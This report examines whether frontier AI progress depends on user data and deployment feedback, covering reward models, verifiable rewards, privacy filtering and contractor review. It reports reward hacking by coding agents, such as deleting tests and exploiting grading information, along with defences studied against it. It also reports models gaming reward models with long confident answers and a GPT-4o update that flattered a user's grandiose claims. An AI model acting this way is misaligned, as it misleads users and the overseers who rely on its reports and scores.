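# Does frontier AI progress depend on public use? User data and deployment feedback as inputs to capability

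## What can public use give an AI lab besides money?

Deployment feedback is what an AI lab learns from people using its models. It includes conversations, users' ratings and corrections, reports of failures, and information about what users wanted a model to do. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gather it through their chatbots and coding assistants. A product can become faster, more pleasant or better suited to its customers without any gain in frontier capability, meaning what the strongest existing models can do on hard tasks, so how much feedback adds to that capability is a separate question.

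In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a policy page updated in March 2026, OpenAI claims that content shared by users "also helps improve [its models'] general capabilities and safety". OpenAI says it further trains ChatGPT on users' conversations unless they opt out, and that it excludes business customers' data by default. It offers no measurement of that improvement. It also doesn't separate users' contributions from those of others. In *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, it groups what users, human trainers and researchers provide into a single category of training data.

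### From raw text to a bug fix

Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a function that averages a list of customer ratings. The function crashes when the list is empty because it divides by zero.

In pre-training, the lab runs a huge amount of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it better predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer requests. Given the faulty function, it might write a second function, or the next comment in an imaginary forum thread. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how labs refine language models, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which correctly completed a phrase about the American president in 2006 and then ran on into unrelated scraps of web text.

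Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, using examples, preferences and reinforcement learning. It produces an assistant that replies to a programmer with a patch. It can also change measured performance substantially. Lambert reports that when the Allen Institute for AI released a second version of its small OLMoE model, changing little except the post-training, the average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48.

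Most deployment feedback that reaches training would enter during post-training, so it matters whether post-training can teach a model anything new. The "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and ability in pre-training, and that later training only selects a format for the answers. If that were right, user feedback could change how a model answers but add little to what it can do. Lambert rejects the hypothesis because base models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems score higher across a range of reasoning tests. But his evidence comes from problems with checkable answers, so it does not show that users' opinions have the same effect.

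Preference data are records of which of two or more answers a person judged better. For example, a model writes two patches for a programmer, one that returns zero for an empty list and one that returns an error message, and the programmer gives explicit feedback by picking one. Feedback is implicit when the programmer just keeps a patch and moves on, or rephrases the request, and the lab can infer a judgement from that behaviour. In both cases the chosen patch may be wrong, and a person may reward an answer for its confidence, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns.

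A lab cannot ask a person about every answer that a model produces during training. It therefore trains a reward model, a second model that predicts human judgements and gives each answer a score. The usual formula for turning scores into predictions comes from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

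If the first patch scores 3 and the second scores 2, the gap is 1, and the reward model predicts that people would prefer the first patch 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. During training, the penalty for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave it. If the programmer picked the first patch, the penalty is 0.31. If the programmer picked the second, the penalty is 1.31, and the training procedure corrects the scores more strongly. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a technical report on a family of reasoning models, describes a reward model built this way on top of a 72-billion-parameter language model. Its developers treat the score as a proxy for quality.

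The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 103 and 102 give the same 73% as 3 and 2, so no point on the scale separates working patches from broken ones. Two patches that both crash can differ by 1 because one comes with a clearer explanation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, makes the general point that comparisons provide a proxy for quality, not an absolute measurement of it.

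Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own attempts at a task. For example, the model writes several patches for the same bug, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make patches like the high-scoring ones more likely.

The patches that people compare should ideally come from the model in training or a closely related one. Researchers call such data on-policy. Comparisons between an older model's patches reveal less about the new model's mistakes. Lambert considers on-policy preference data important for good results but concedes that the need for it is not well documented. A product's users judge the version currently deployed, so their judgements are nearly on-policy, though that version is usually one release behind the model in training.

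For some tasks, a program can compute the score, so the lab doesn't need anyone's opinion. Such a score is called a verifiable reward. For the averaging function, the lab writes tests (the ratings 4 and 2 must give 3, and an empty list must not cause a crash), runs the model's patch against them, and awards 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

A reinforcement-learning environment is the simulated workplace around such a check. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a system for training coding agents, builds each task from a problem statement, a code repository and a checking program. The agent opens files, edits them and runs commands in an isolated sandbox, and the checker grades the result once, at the end. Training compares a group of attempts at the same task, so a task on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails gives the model nothing to learn from. Lambert reports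 that many developers keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. A supply of problems at the right difficulty is therefore useful regardless of who or what judges the answers. Using rewards that came from running code rather than from anyone's approval, Du and colleagues raised a mid-sized open model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, from 64.0% to 70.4%. The model was well short of the frontier.

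Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the lab wanted to reward. A model could delete the test for the empty list, or write a patch that returns the right answer for the tested lists and nonsense for all others. Du and colleagues observed agents taking shortcuts that exposed grading information. In response, they hide the repository's history while the agent works and control its network access through a component the agent cannot modify. Loopholes like these can greatly reduce how much real skill a model learns. In the 20 training runs of *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026), having a second model repair faulty environments during training cut reward hacking from 36.9% to 0.06%. The share of held-out tasks solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 21.7% to 46.7%.

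### Four channels from use to capability

Users can affect the next model through four channels. The most direct is training signal. Conversations, ratings and edits that users keep can become examples to imitate, preference pairs, or new problems for a training environment. The programmer's request is useful even if the programmer never rates anything, because it describes a real bug that somebody wanted to fix.

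A lab can use public feedback to measure a model's quality without training on it. It can show users answers from two versions of a model and release the version they prefer more often. Lambert notes that some applications use these choices to train future models, while others use them only to compare models.

A single user report can reveal a failure. Suppose the patch passes every test, and a user then reports that the function breaks when one of the ratings is blank. That report is enough for an engineer to write the missing test. A thousand more identical reports would add little beyond showing how common the problem is.

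Public use also influences what a lab researches. If many requests concern large, old codebases, a lab may assign researchers to that problem. Lambert describes a cycle in which a product question becomes a post-training question and, when the work succeeds, moves into earlier stages of training. His examples include image understanding and tool use.

OpenAI's account of how it uses volunteered data fits this division fairly well. Developers who use its models through the API, the interface by which other software calls them, can choose to share their data, and OpenAI says it uses that data to identify usage patterns, measure quality, and inform future evaluation and training. But the channels need different amounts of data and different permissions. For example, a business customer whose conversations OpenAI keeps out of training can still report a fault or ask for a feature.

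### The same money, no users

Users also bring in revenue, which pays for chips and researchers, so a lab with many users may have a strong model without having learned anything from them. One way to exclude the effect of money is to imagine a lab with the same funds, chips and staff as a leading company, but no outside users. What would it lose, how soon would the loss be noticeable, and how much would a replacement cost?

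The imaginary lab can hire experts, buy environments and generate synthetic data, which is training data written by models. Its own staff and automated agents can use its models all day. It cannot release a model to consumers or businesses, or enter one in a comparison arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models. Other companies carry on as before, which matters because a lab that trains on the output of a rival's model benefits indirectly from whatever that model learned from its users. This inexpensive substitute might not exist if no lab had users.

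Without public use, a lab would lose its flow of preference data from users. A stock of old conversations would delay the effect, but it would become less useful as new models made new mistakes. The lab could buy human preference data instead. Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. Buyers can expect to discard more of the early batches, and they have to book workers with scarce skills, such as coding, weeks ahead. A lab that can fund frontier training can afford many such contracts.

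Lambert also writes that frontier labs treat human preference data as a competitive moat. This suggests that money alone can't easily buy the equivalent, but it does not prove that users are hard to replace, because the data include the work of paid annotators. Paid annotators may still lack a user's stake in the outcome. A hired programmer can compare two patches competently but, unlike a user, won't have to run either of them next month.

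The answer may differ between channels. Someone who thinks verifiable rewards drive most progress would expect the imaginary lab to lose little training signal, but could still expect it to miss failures that only a large and varied public would find.

### Satisfaction and capability

A rise in user satisfaction, or in retention (the share of users who come back), is evidence about the product. Speed, price, tools, interface and style all affect these measures, not always in obvious ways. Lambert observes that users can think a model less intelligent if it replies too fast. He describes preference training as largely a matter of style, with a smaller gain in capability, and credits verifiable rewards with raising performance in domains where a program can check the answer.

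Approval can also stop reflecting quality. When a lab trains a model heavily against a reward model, the score can keep rising after the model's usefulness has begun to fall. Lambert's examples include models that learned to write long, confident answers that scored well but were no more helpful. He also cites an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic. When a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", the model responded with admiration.

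Frontier capability may also rise with little change in user satisfaction if most requests are much easier than the hardest tasks the model can do. If a model already fixes the empty-list bug every time, gaining the ability to restructure a whole codebase won't make that programmer any more satisfied.

User behaviour still carries some information about capability. A patch that stays in a working program for months has probably met a harder standard than one that a user gave a thumbs-up on the day. But to show that deployment feedback raised frontier capability, a lab would have to train two copies of the same starting model with equal computing power, only one of them with user signals, and compare them on hard tasks whose scores do not depend on users' approval. Even that experiment would isolate only the effect of the training signal, because both copies would benefit from any failures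 that users had already exposed and any research directions that their requests had suggested.

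## Why does it matter whether frontier progress depends on users?

If a well-funded lab with no outside users would fall behind, society has some control over the pace of AI research without passing any law, because hospitals, banks and schools that were slow to adopt AI would also be slow to supply the experience the next model needed. If the lab would keep up without users, a company with enough chips could get far ahead of every public model before outsiders knew what it had built.

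"Adoption puts a speed limit on innovation," writes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in *AI as Normal Technology*, the slides for a talk about his paper with Sayash Kapoor. How strict that limit is depends on how adoption is measured. He cites figures from August 2024 showing that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that this use made up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Both figures are surely higher now. But if models have to learn from being used at work, the share of hours matters more than the share of adults.

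The answer also affects how much a lab loses by holding a model back. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, points out that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but released it to the public only in June. If models learned mainly from deployment, Anthropic would have given up four months of learning, and a rival with a weaker model could have used the time to catch up. Labs would then feel pressure to release their best models early. They might also offer discounts to customers who allow training on their work, and refuse their best models to companies that don't. If progress doesn't need users, a lab that delays release by four months loses revenue but little capability.

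Regulators would also have to look in different places. Patel thinks checks before release make little sense for a model that changes every day, and suggests monthly or quarterly inspections. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI policy may focus too much on models that labs use only internally. He expects the next phase of progress to come from deployment, and thinks organisations with records of real work have more bargaining power than they realise. If he is wrong, a rule that applies only when a model reaches the public would come too late.

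### The case for learning from the world

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people adopt the products, and organisations and laws slowly adapt. According to *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts analysis of their paper, each stage needs the one before it, but feedback from the later stages also helps the early ones advance. Both men reviewed the analysis in draft.

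Their main example is the self-driving car. Better software let cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the software. This cycle took more than two decades. By contrast, the chess program AlphaZero surpassed every human player after about three hours of games against itself. It could learn from simulated games because the rules of chess are enough to simulate the game perfectly, whereas nobody can yet do the same for driving on a city street.

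Narayanan and Kapoor think much other work resembles driving more than chess. Companies keep valuable knowledge secret, and employees have never written down a lot of what they know. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy may require experiments on people, which societies rightly limit. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two resulting delays: developers have to wait for real-world data, and people may not want to be test subjects while a system still has faults.

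Self-driving is a favourable example for this argument because a car's mistake can kill someone. A coding assistant's mistake usually wastes a few minutes, and many programmers can run into such mistakes on the same day. A feedback loop that took decades for cars might take weeks for software, so even if progress depends on use, it doesn't have to be slow.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since made clear that their wider forecast does not depend on slow research. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they expect AI's effects on society to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system. They still doubt that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, would produce superintelligence. They think better technical design can't remove some of the obstacles to building and deploying powerful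 systems, because those obstacles lie outside the systems. But they concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

Reed explains in more detail why a closed lab would get stuck, in an essay he admits contains "bombastic claims". He thinks models become good at what they can practise, and that the material for practising most jobs doesn't exist. Programmers' work survives as code, but a founder who persuades investors to fund a company leaves, at most, some advice about how to do it. Reed compares training on such advice to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. The usual reply is that future models will learn from much less data, but he answers that this doesn't help if there is no relevant data.

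Reed also doubts that a lab could simulate the missing practice, because nobody knows which of two new products customers will prefer until they choose. A simulator's answer would only be a guess. He traces this idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek and illustrates it with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. Reed spends weeks planning his strategy, and the other players make it useless within about five minutes.

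This argument gives good reason to think that AI needs contact with the world, but weaker reason to think that it needs public use. A lab that bought an accounting firm and used its models there would see how they performed with real clients, including the consequences of their mistakes, without releasing anything. Reed allows for this, suggesting that labs might recreate parts of the economy themselves or take over one industry after another. His conclusion is also about superintelligence in every field. He accepts that code is an exception, so a closed lab could still make rapid progress in programming, which is a large part of what people now mean by frontier capability.

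### The case for learning on the job

Other arguments for dependence concern an ability models don't yet have, learning from experience. Patel (2025) thinks the main defect of language models is that they don't improve with experience the way an employee does. A user can correct a model's drafts until it writes good ones, but the model loses most of that understanding when the session ends. Notes for the next session help only a little. Patel compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by having each student try once, write down what went wrong and hand the notes to the next beginner.

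Models lack continual learning, the ability to keep updating themselves from their work after release. Unlike human employees, copies of a model could pool what they had learned, so that one AI would in effect learn every job at once. Patel calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and thinks it could happen without further progress in algorithms. In his 2026 essay he adds that a lead would grow by itself, because the best model would attract the most complicated work and feedback on that work would improve it further.

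Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck. Sutskever runs Safe Superintelligence, which set out in 2024 to build superintelligence without selling other products along the way. One can therefore believe that an AI must learn from experience without believing that the experience must come from customers.

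Some of the best reasons to doubt the growing lead come from Patel himself. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, expects diminishing returns. The first thousand copies of a model to work as consultants would each learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. He guesses that the benefit might follow a power law in the number of deployed copies. In a simple version,

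remaining errors = C × n^(−k)

where n is the number of copies at work, C is a constant and k measures how quickly experience pays off. Patel gives no value for k, and the size of the advantage depends heavily on it. If k is 0.1, a lab with ten times as many copies at work as its rival makes about 21% fewer errors. If k is 0.5, it makes about 68% fewer.

Earlier predictions of this kind have not been very accurate. In April 2024, Van Hautte (2024), the co-founder of a software company, wrote in *The race for human-AI interaction usage data is on* that he expected companies with data from many users to pull ahead that year, much as Google had in search. By December 2025, Patel saw no such lead. The top companies kept changing places, and he thought users' engagement with chatbots had done very little to reduce competition.

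In *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, lvwerra argues that no lab that sells access to its model can stay ahead for long, because rivals can train on the model's answers. The whole industry could therefore depend on user data without any company gaining a lasting lead from it.

Patel's argument also depends on the lessons reaching the general model. A copy that has learned one law firm's filing system is more useful to that firm, and harder for the firm to give up, but it is no better at anything else. Patel concedes that merging many customers' copies into the main model may be harder than updating a single copy, though he expects labs to solve the problem.

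### The case for progress behind closed doors

In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, a lab automates programming and then AI research, and its models make most of their progress inside the company. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also treats better software as a major source of progress, and argues that software will probably improve faster as AI takes over more of the research.

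Internal use can plausibly improve an AI system at programming and AI research, because a lab's own work provides real tasks and much of the feedback on how well the system did them. For example, if the system writes faster training code, the next training run finishes sooner, and nobody outside the lab has to rate the result.

The harder step is from superhuman coding to all other work. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. In a comment on Patel's 2025 essay, one of the scenario's authors gave even odds by the end of 2028. He expected superhuman coders to speed up research so much that inventions which seemed due in 2032 would arrive within the same year. Second Thoughts mentions another route, in which a superhuman programmer might have picked up general skills, such as planning and keeping track of a long task, that carry over to other jobs.

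Inventors don't need to have the abilities they give their machines. AlphaZero's programmers, for example, couldn't have beaten it at chess. So an automated researcher that lacks a child's ability to learn from experience might still discover how to do it, though Patel finds this very implausible. Reed makes the better objection that a lab can't tell which of two learning methods is better without a varied set of real problems to try them on. The lab could test how quickly each one picks up an unfamiliar programming language or game, but the faster one might still do badly in an office.

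The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also replied to Patel. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing when something goes well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning could do the same for a model. Sometimes a colleague provides the feedback, but often people look at the result themselves. Greenblatt says current models are worse than people at judging their own work reliably and learn less from each attempt. He regards both as differences of degree that are shrinking. Until these gaps close, labs can compensate by building many training environments and using more computing power where feedback is scarce.

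He also estimates that if a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, a training run of 10²⁷ operations equals more than 3,000 lifetimes of thought. With computing power similar to that run's, an AI that learned as efficiently as a person could therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. Reed's objection applies here too, since 3,000 lifetimes of thought in a data centre would include very little experience of running a hospital.

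But neither camp expects AI to learn in complete isolation, though the data from real work that it needs doesn't have to come from the public. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the lab retrains its models every week and eventually every day, using more and more real-world data gathered on the job. And lvwerra, who thinks that models learn only what they have data for, still concludes that the competitive advantage lies with models that a lab never releases, because the lab can train them on high-quality internal data and rivals can't copy them.

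### Which facts would settle it

People disagree about whether signals from users teach models hard skills. Ratings may teach a model little beyond what people like, but Reed and Patel mostly mean the results of real deployments, such as whether the customer bought the product or the plan worked. Their argument therefore depends much more on whether these results improve capability than on whether ratings do.

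The two sides also disagree about how closely simulated work resembles real work. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software issues. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the health-records company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, which seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Both examples show that a lab can overestimate its own progress, but not that only users can correct it. A lab could pay maintainers to grade solutions, or run a trial in a few hospitals. Reed doubts that such repairs can keep up. He points to Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, which says that one engineer spends a week on an environment to fix a single observed failure. At that rate, 200 engineers could build about 10,000 environments a year. A rich lab could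 afford that but would still have to know which failures to fix.

A lab needs outside users less if its own use is varied enough to reveal its models' weaknesses. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily learn to do it. Patel answers that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and that a job contains a hundred such judgements a day, few of which would come up inside an AI company. Greenblatt thinks missing local knowledge is usually not the main problem. He wrote in mid-2025 that AI agents doing software engineering couldn't match a person who had three hours, mostly because they were bad at acting independently or got confused. A lab can find and fix weaknesses like those by using the agents on its own code.

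## How do conversations and ratings become training data?

A lab has to convert feedback into a form it can train on, and loses most of it in the process. Suppose a ChatGPT user asks for an email telling her landlord that the boiler has broken, and pastes in her name, address and phone number. The first draft has four paragraphs, two apologies and an emoji. She replies, "Shorter, and stop apologising." The second draft is good, so she sends it and closes the window without rating either draft.

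### Permission and personal details

Her account settings determine whether OpenAI may use the conversation for training. The setting that allows it is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*. If she turns it off, the change applies only to later conversations. Even after she opts out, if she clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation around it. Deleting a chat doesn't always remove it, because OpenAI can keep a copy that it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from her account.

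OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default, but it offers some of them free tokens for sharing it. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, eligible developers who share their traffic get up to a million free tokens a day on the larger models and up to ten million on the smaller ones. OpenAI evidently places some value on the data, though free tokens also attract developers.

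OpenAI (2025) says it separates a chat's text from the user's account and filters out identifying information before using the chat to improve its models. One of its tools for this kind of work is Privacy Filter, a small language model that OpenAI has also released to the public. Privacy Filter processes a whole text in one pass and labels each token as ordinary or as part of one of eight categories of personal detail, including names, addresses, phone numbers, private dates and passwords. The software then joins neighbouring labels and replaces each detail with a placeholder. In OpenAI's example, an office email about a product launch, the filter masks the launch date and a project file number along with the names, so the email also loses some useful content.

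On a public benchmark, the filter caught 98% of personal details, and 94% of what it masked was personal. OpenAI warns that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and makes more mistakes in short texts.

### Users' questions, contractors' judgements

Many people ask for nearly the same thing, so a lab also has to choose a varied sample. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI chose prompts for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors wrote the prompts for the first version because people seldom gave the original GPT-3 direct instructions. Some imitated uses that customers had described when applying for access. Once an early InstructGPT was running in the Playground, a web page for trying out models, OpenAI collected the prompts people typed there. OpenAI repeatedly notified these users that it might train on their data.

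OpenAI removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and took no more than 200 from any one user. It also used different users for the training and test sets, because otherwise the model might have scored well just because it had been trained on the same person's requests.

These users supplied questions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for a set of about 13,000 prompts and, for a set of 33,000, ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. Ranking saves time because nine ranked answers yield 36 pairwise comparisons (9 × 8 / 2). OpenAI trained a reward model on these comparisons, then used it for reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, all from users and none with human labels. A penalty kept the language model from drifting too far from its starting point.

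The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI acknowledged that someone who sees only the prompt may misread what the user wanted. For example, a contractor might easily prefer a long, polite letter to a landlord when the user wanted something else.

OpenAI still pays people to grade answers to real prompts. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, a 404 Media report based partly on leaked internal documents, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full. According to International Business Times' summary of the report, reviewers see the conversation and a summary of the user's past chats, which can include a location. They write down what the user was trying to do, then criticise several versions of the answer and rate each from one to seven. A lab can turn these ratings into preference data by treating an answer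 rated six as preferred to one rated three.

Under the guidelines, reviewers look for flattery, emojis, patronising language and "AI-speak". The model also must not claim experiences, as in "as a chef, I like to". The first draft of the boiler email would score badly. But Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that reviewers flag obvious mistakes without otherwise checking facts, and infers that other teams do the fact-checking. A concise, polite email that cited a non-existent tenancy law could therefore get a high rating. One reviewer, who earned more than $50 an hour, complained that the guidelines kept changing and sometimes contradicted each other. If so, the same answer might get different ratings in different months.

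### Predicting a click

Users rate answers for free, but most answers never get a rating. A lab can train a classifier on the rated answers to predict how users would rate the others. The classifier gives each new answer a score. The logistic function, which reward models apply to the difference between two answers' scores, converts this single score into the chance of a thumbs-up. A score of −3 means a 5% chance, and −2 means 12%. Reinforcement learning can then use the score as a reward.

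The lab has to decide how to treat users who didn't click. If it counts their silence as disapproval, the classifier partly learns which kinds of people and topics attract clicks. If it ignores them, the classifier learns only from a minority who may have unusual tastes.

The same kind of classifier can predict whether a user will send another message. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) cite earlier projects that learned from thumbs, written comments and even the length of users' replies. Their own results suggest that continued conversation is a poor sign of success. They used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. Users were trying again with feedback or a clarification in 26.5% of messages, and expressing satisfaction in only 1.25%. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages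 were such retries. Rewarding continuation would have favoured the bad draft of the boiler email, which drew a reply, over the good one, which ended the conversation.

### Learning from the next message

A reply like "Shorter, and stop apologising" is more informative than a thumbs-down because it identifies the faults, and a model can usually correct its answer after reading it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) uses this ability to train the model without a reward model or human labels.

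Their method starts with the conversation so far, the model's draft and the user's next message. It records the probability the model gave to each token as it wrote the draft. It then puts the user's next message into the prompt, labelled as a future message, and the same model recalculates the probability of every token in the same draft. No one has to generate a new answer. The training signal for each token is

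A = log(probability with the next message / probability without it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gave "sorry" a probability of 0.30 when it wrote the draft and 0.03 once the complaint was in the prompt. Then A = log(0.03/0.30) = −2.3, and training makes "sorry" less likely in similar emails. If "boiler" goes from 0.60 to 0.63, A is only 0.05, and training barely affects it. The next person who asks for a similar email should get a shorter one without having to complain. This is a form of self-distillation, because the model with the complaint in its prompt acts as teacher to the same model without it.

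An irrelevant follow-up message does little harm. When a user received an email and then asked for 27 × 4, the probabilities hardly changed, so the model had almost nothing to learn.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the method on four small open models, using 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model judges the answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, rose from 83.9 to 85.0. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained eight points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard maths and coding prompts. When trained on a random sample of WildChat instead, Qwen3-8B improved less on AlpacaEval and IFEval, and its score on the hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

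Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%, partly because older, weaker models had written some of those answers. The complaints were all about answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4, rather than from the model being trained. A company that trained on complaints about its own chatbot might get better results, but it would also attract people who try to train the model into bad behaviour. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself distinguish a hostile correction from an honest one.

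Jin and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, turn a user's complaint into a preference pair. Their model rewrites its draft to address the complaint, and the new draft becomes the preferred answer and the old one the rejected answer. They then use direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one without the usual reinforcement-learning step. The training input also includes a short profile of the user's tastes, drawn from earlier conversations, so the model can learn to write short emails for a user who likes them without doing so for everyone.

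Real feedback was noisy, so Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. On their test of held-out WildChat conversations, the method gained 23.4 points with this filtering and only 2.5 without it. Data from 1,268 users also produced a better model than the same amount of data from ten users.

For each request that drew no complaint, the model wrote 64 answers. A reward model given the user's profile scored them, and the best and worst became a pair. Training on these pairs raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's AlpacaEval score from 20.9% to 77.9%. The score still reached 77.0% when the reward model wasn't given the profile, so the profile accounted for very little of the gain. It mattered more on the WildChat test of personalisation, where it raised the win rate from 52.7% to 61.0%.

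Jin and colleagues also report that corrections raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. They had no public record of real users correcting difficult reasoning, so they simulated users who pointed out faulty steps that human annotators had already located in maths solutions. The result suggests that accurate corrections can teach reasoning, but ordinary users may not be able to supply them.

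### From training to release

User signals can also train software around the model. GPT-5 launched in August 2025 with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company continuously trained the router on "real signals", including when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct. If people kept switching to the reasoning model for questions about tenancy law, the router could learn to send those questions there immediately. Users would get better answers even though neither model had improved. The router could also make the product worse. Fortune (2025) reported that many critics blamed the router for the backlash against GPT-5 at launch.

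When training changes the model itself, the lab needs to test for skills that have worsened. Reinforcement learning lowered InstructGPT's scores on some public language benchmarks, so OpenAI mixed pre-training text back into the training. The lab can release a version that passes such tests, and users' conversations with it supply new training material. OpenAI described the same cycle for InstructGPT, in which contractors compared answers from the current best model and OpenAI used the comparisons to train the next reward model.

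### What remains of a million conversations

The table shows a million conversations passing through a next-message pipeline. No lab has supplied these rates. Kleine Buening and colleagues report the measured ones, which come from WildChat and WildFeedback. Applying them to a current chatbot is an assumption.

| Step | Rate | Basis | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings allow training | 60% | Assumption | 600,000 conversations |
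| Not a duplicate, spam or too personal | 50% | Assumption | 300,000 conversations |
| Selected for signs of feedback | 3% | Measured on WildChat; assumed to apply here | 9,000 conversations |
| User sent a follow-up | 70% | Measured on WildFeedback; assumed to apply here | 6,300 conversations |
| Training items per conversation | About 3.6 | Measured on WildFeedback; assumed to apply here | 22,500 items |
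| Passes the quality filter | 50% | Assumption | 11,250 items |
| The new model still makes the mistake | 40% | Assumption | 4,500 items |

At this rate, a lab would need about 7.3 million conversations to collect 33,000 items, the number of prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. Assuming each starts one conversation a week, they would produce that many conversations in under an hour and a half.

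Collecting 33,000 items about hard tasks could take longer. If one conversation in 10,000 involves a task at the limit of the model's ability (also an assumption), it would take more than a year and a half. By then, newer models might have stopped making many of the same mistakes.

Paid reviewers can work with conversations that contain no feedback, so they could grade any of the 300,000 left after the second step. Assuming 15 minutes per conversation, reviewing them all at $50 an hour would cost $3.75 million. A frontier lab could afford that, but it would still have to find enough reviewers who could judge the difficult answers.

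### What the labs disclose

Google's privacy notice for its Gemini chatbot warns that people may review some saved chats. Fortune (2023) described contractors comparing pairs of answers from Gemini's predecessor, Bard, under guidelines that covered specificity, freshness and coherence. The contractors could use their own knowledge or a quick web search to spot misleading claims. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* quotes a later statement from Google that its raters' scores help it measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". That would make the ratings a quality test rather than training data, though Google could still use them to choose between two versions of a model.

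Anthropic told 404 Media that it uses human review to improve Claude, but only on conversations from users who have turned on the "Help improve our AI models" setting. Before review, it removes account identifiers such as email addresses, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*. International Business Times describes the setting as opt-in, but Tom's Hardware writes that such settings are on by default in every chatbot it can think of.

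Jin and colleagues give a much fuller technical account than any of these statements, but they trained on public conversations with ChatGPT, so their paper doesn't show how Meta uses conversations from its own products.

The Insider notes that the leaked Project Lily documents don't identify the model that the ratings help to train. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists information from users as one part of datasets containing trillions of tokens, but gives no amounts. An outsider can't tell from it whether users' conversations make up a tenth or a thousandth of the post-training data.

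## Does training on user signals make models more capable or only better liked?

Published experiments partly answer this question, which the labs' disclosures leave open. In most of them, training on signals from users made models more popular or better at following instructions, with little or no gain on hard problems. The largest experiment comes from Meta, whose users can create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters, all based on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

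### Fifteen versions of a chat companion

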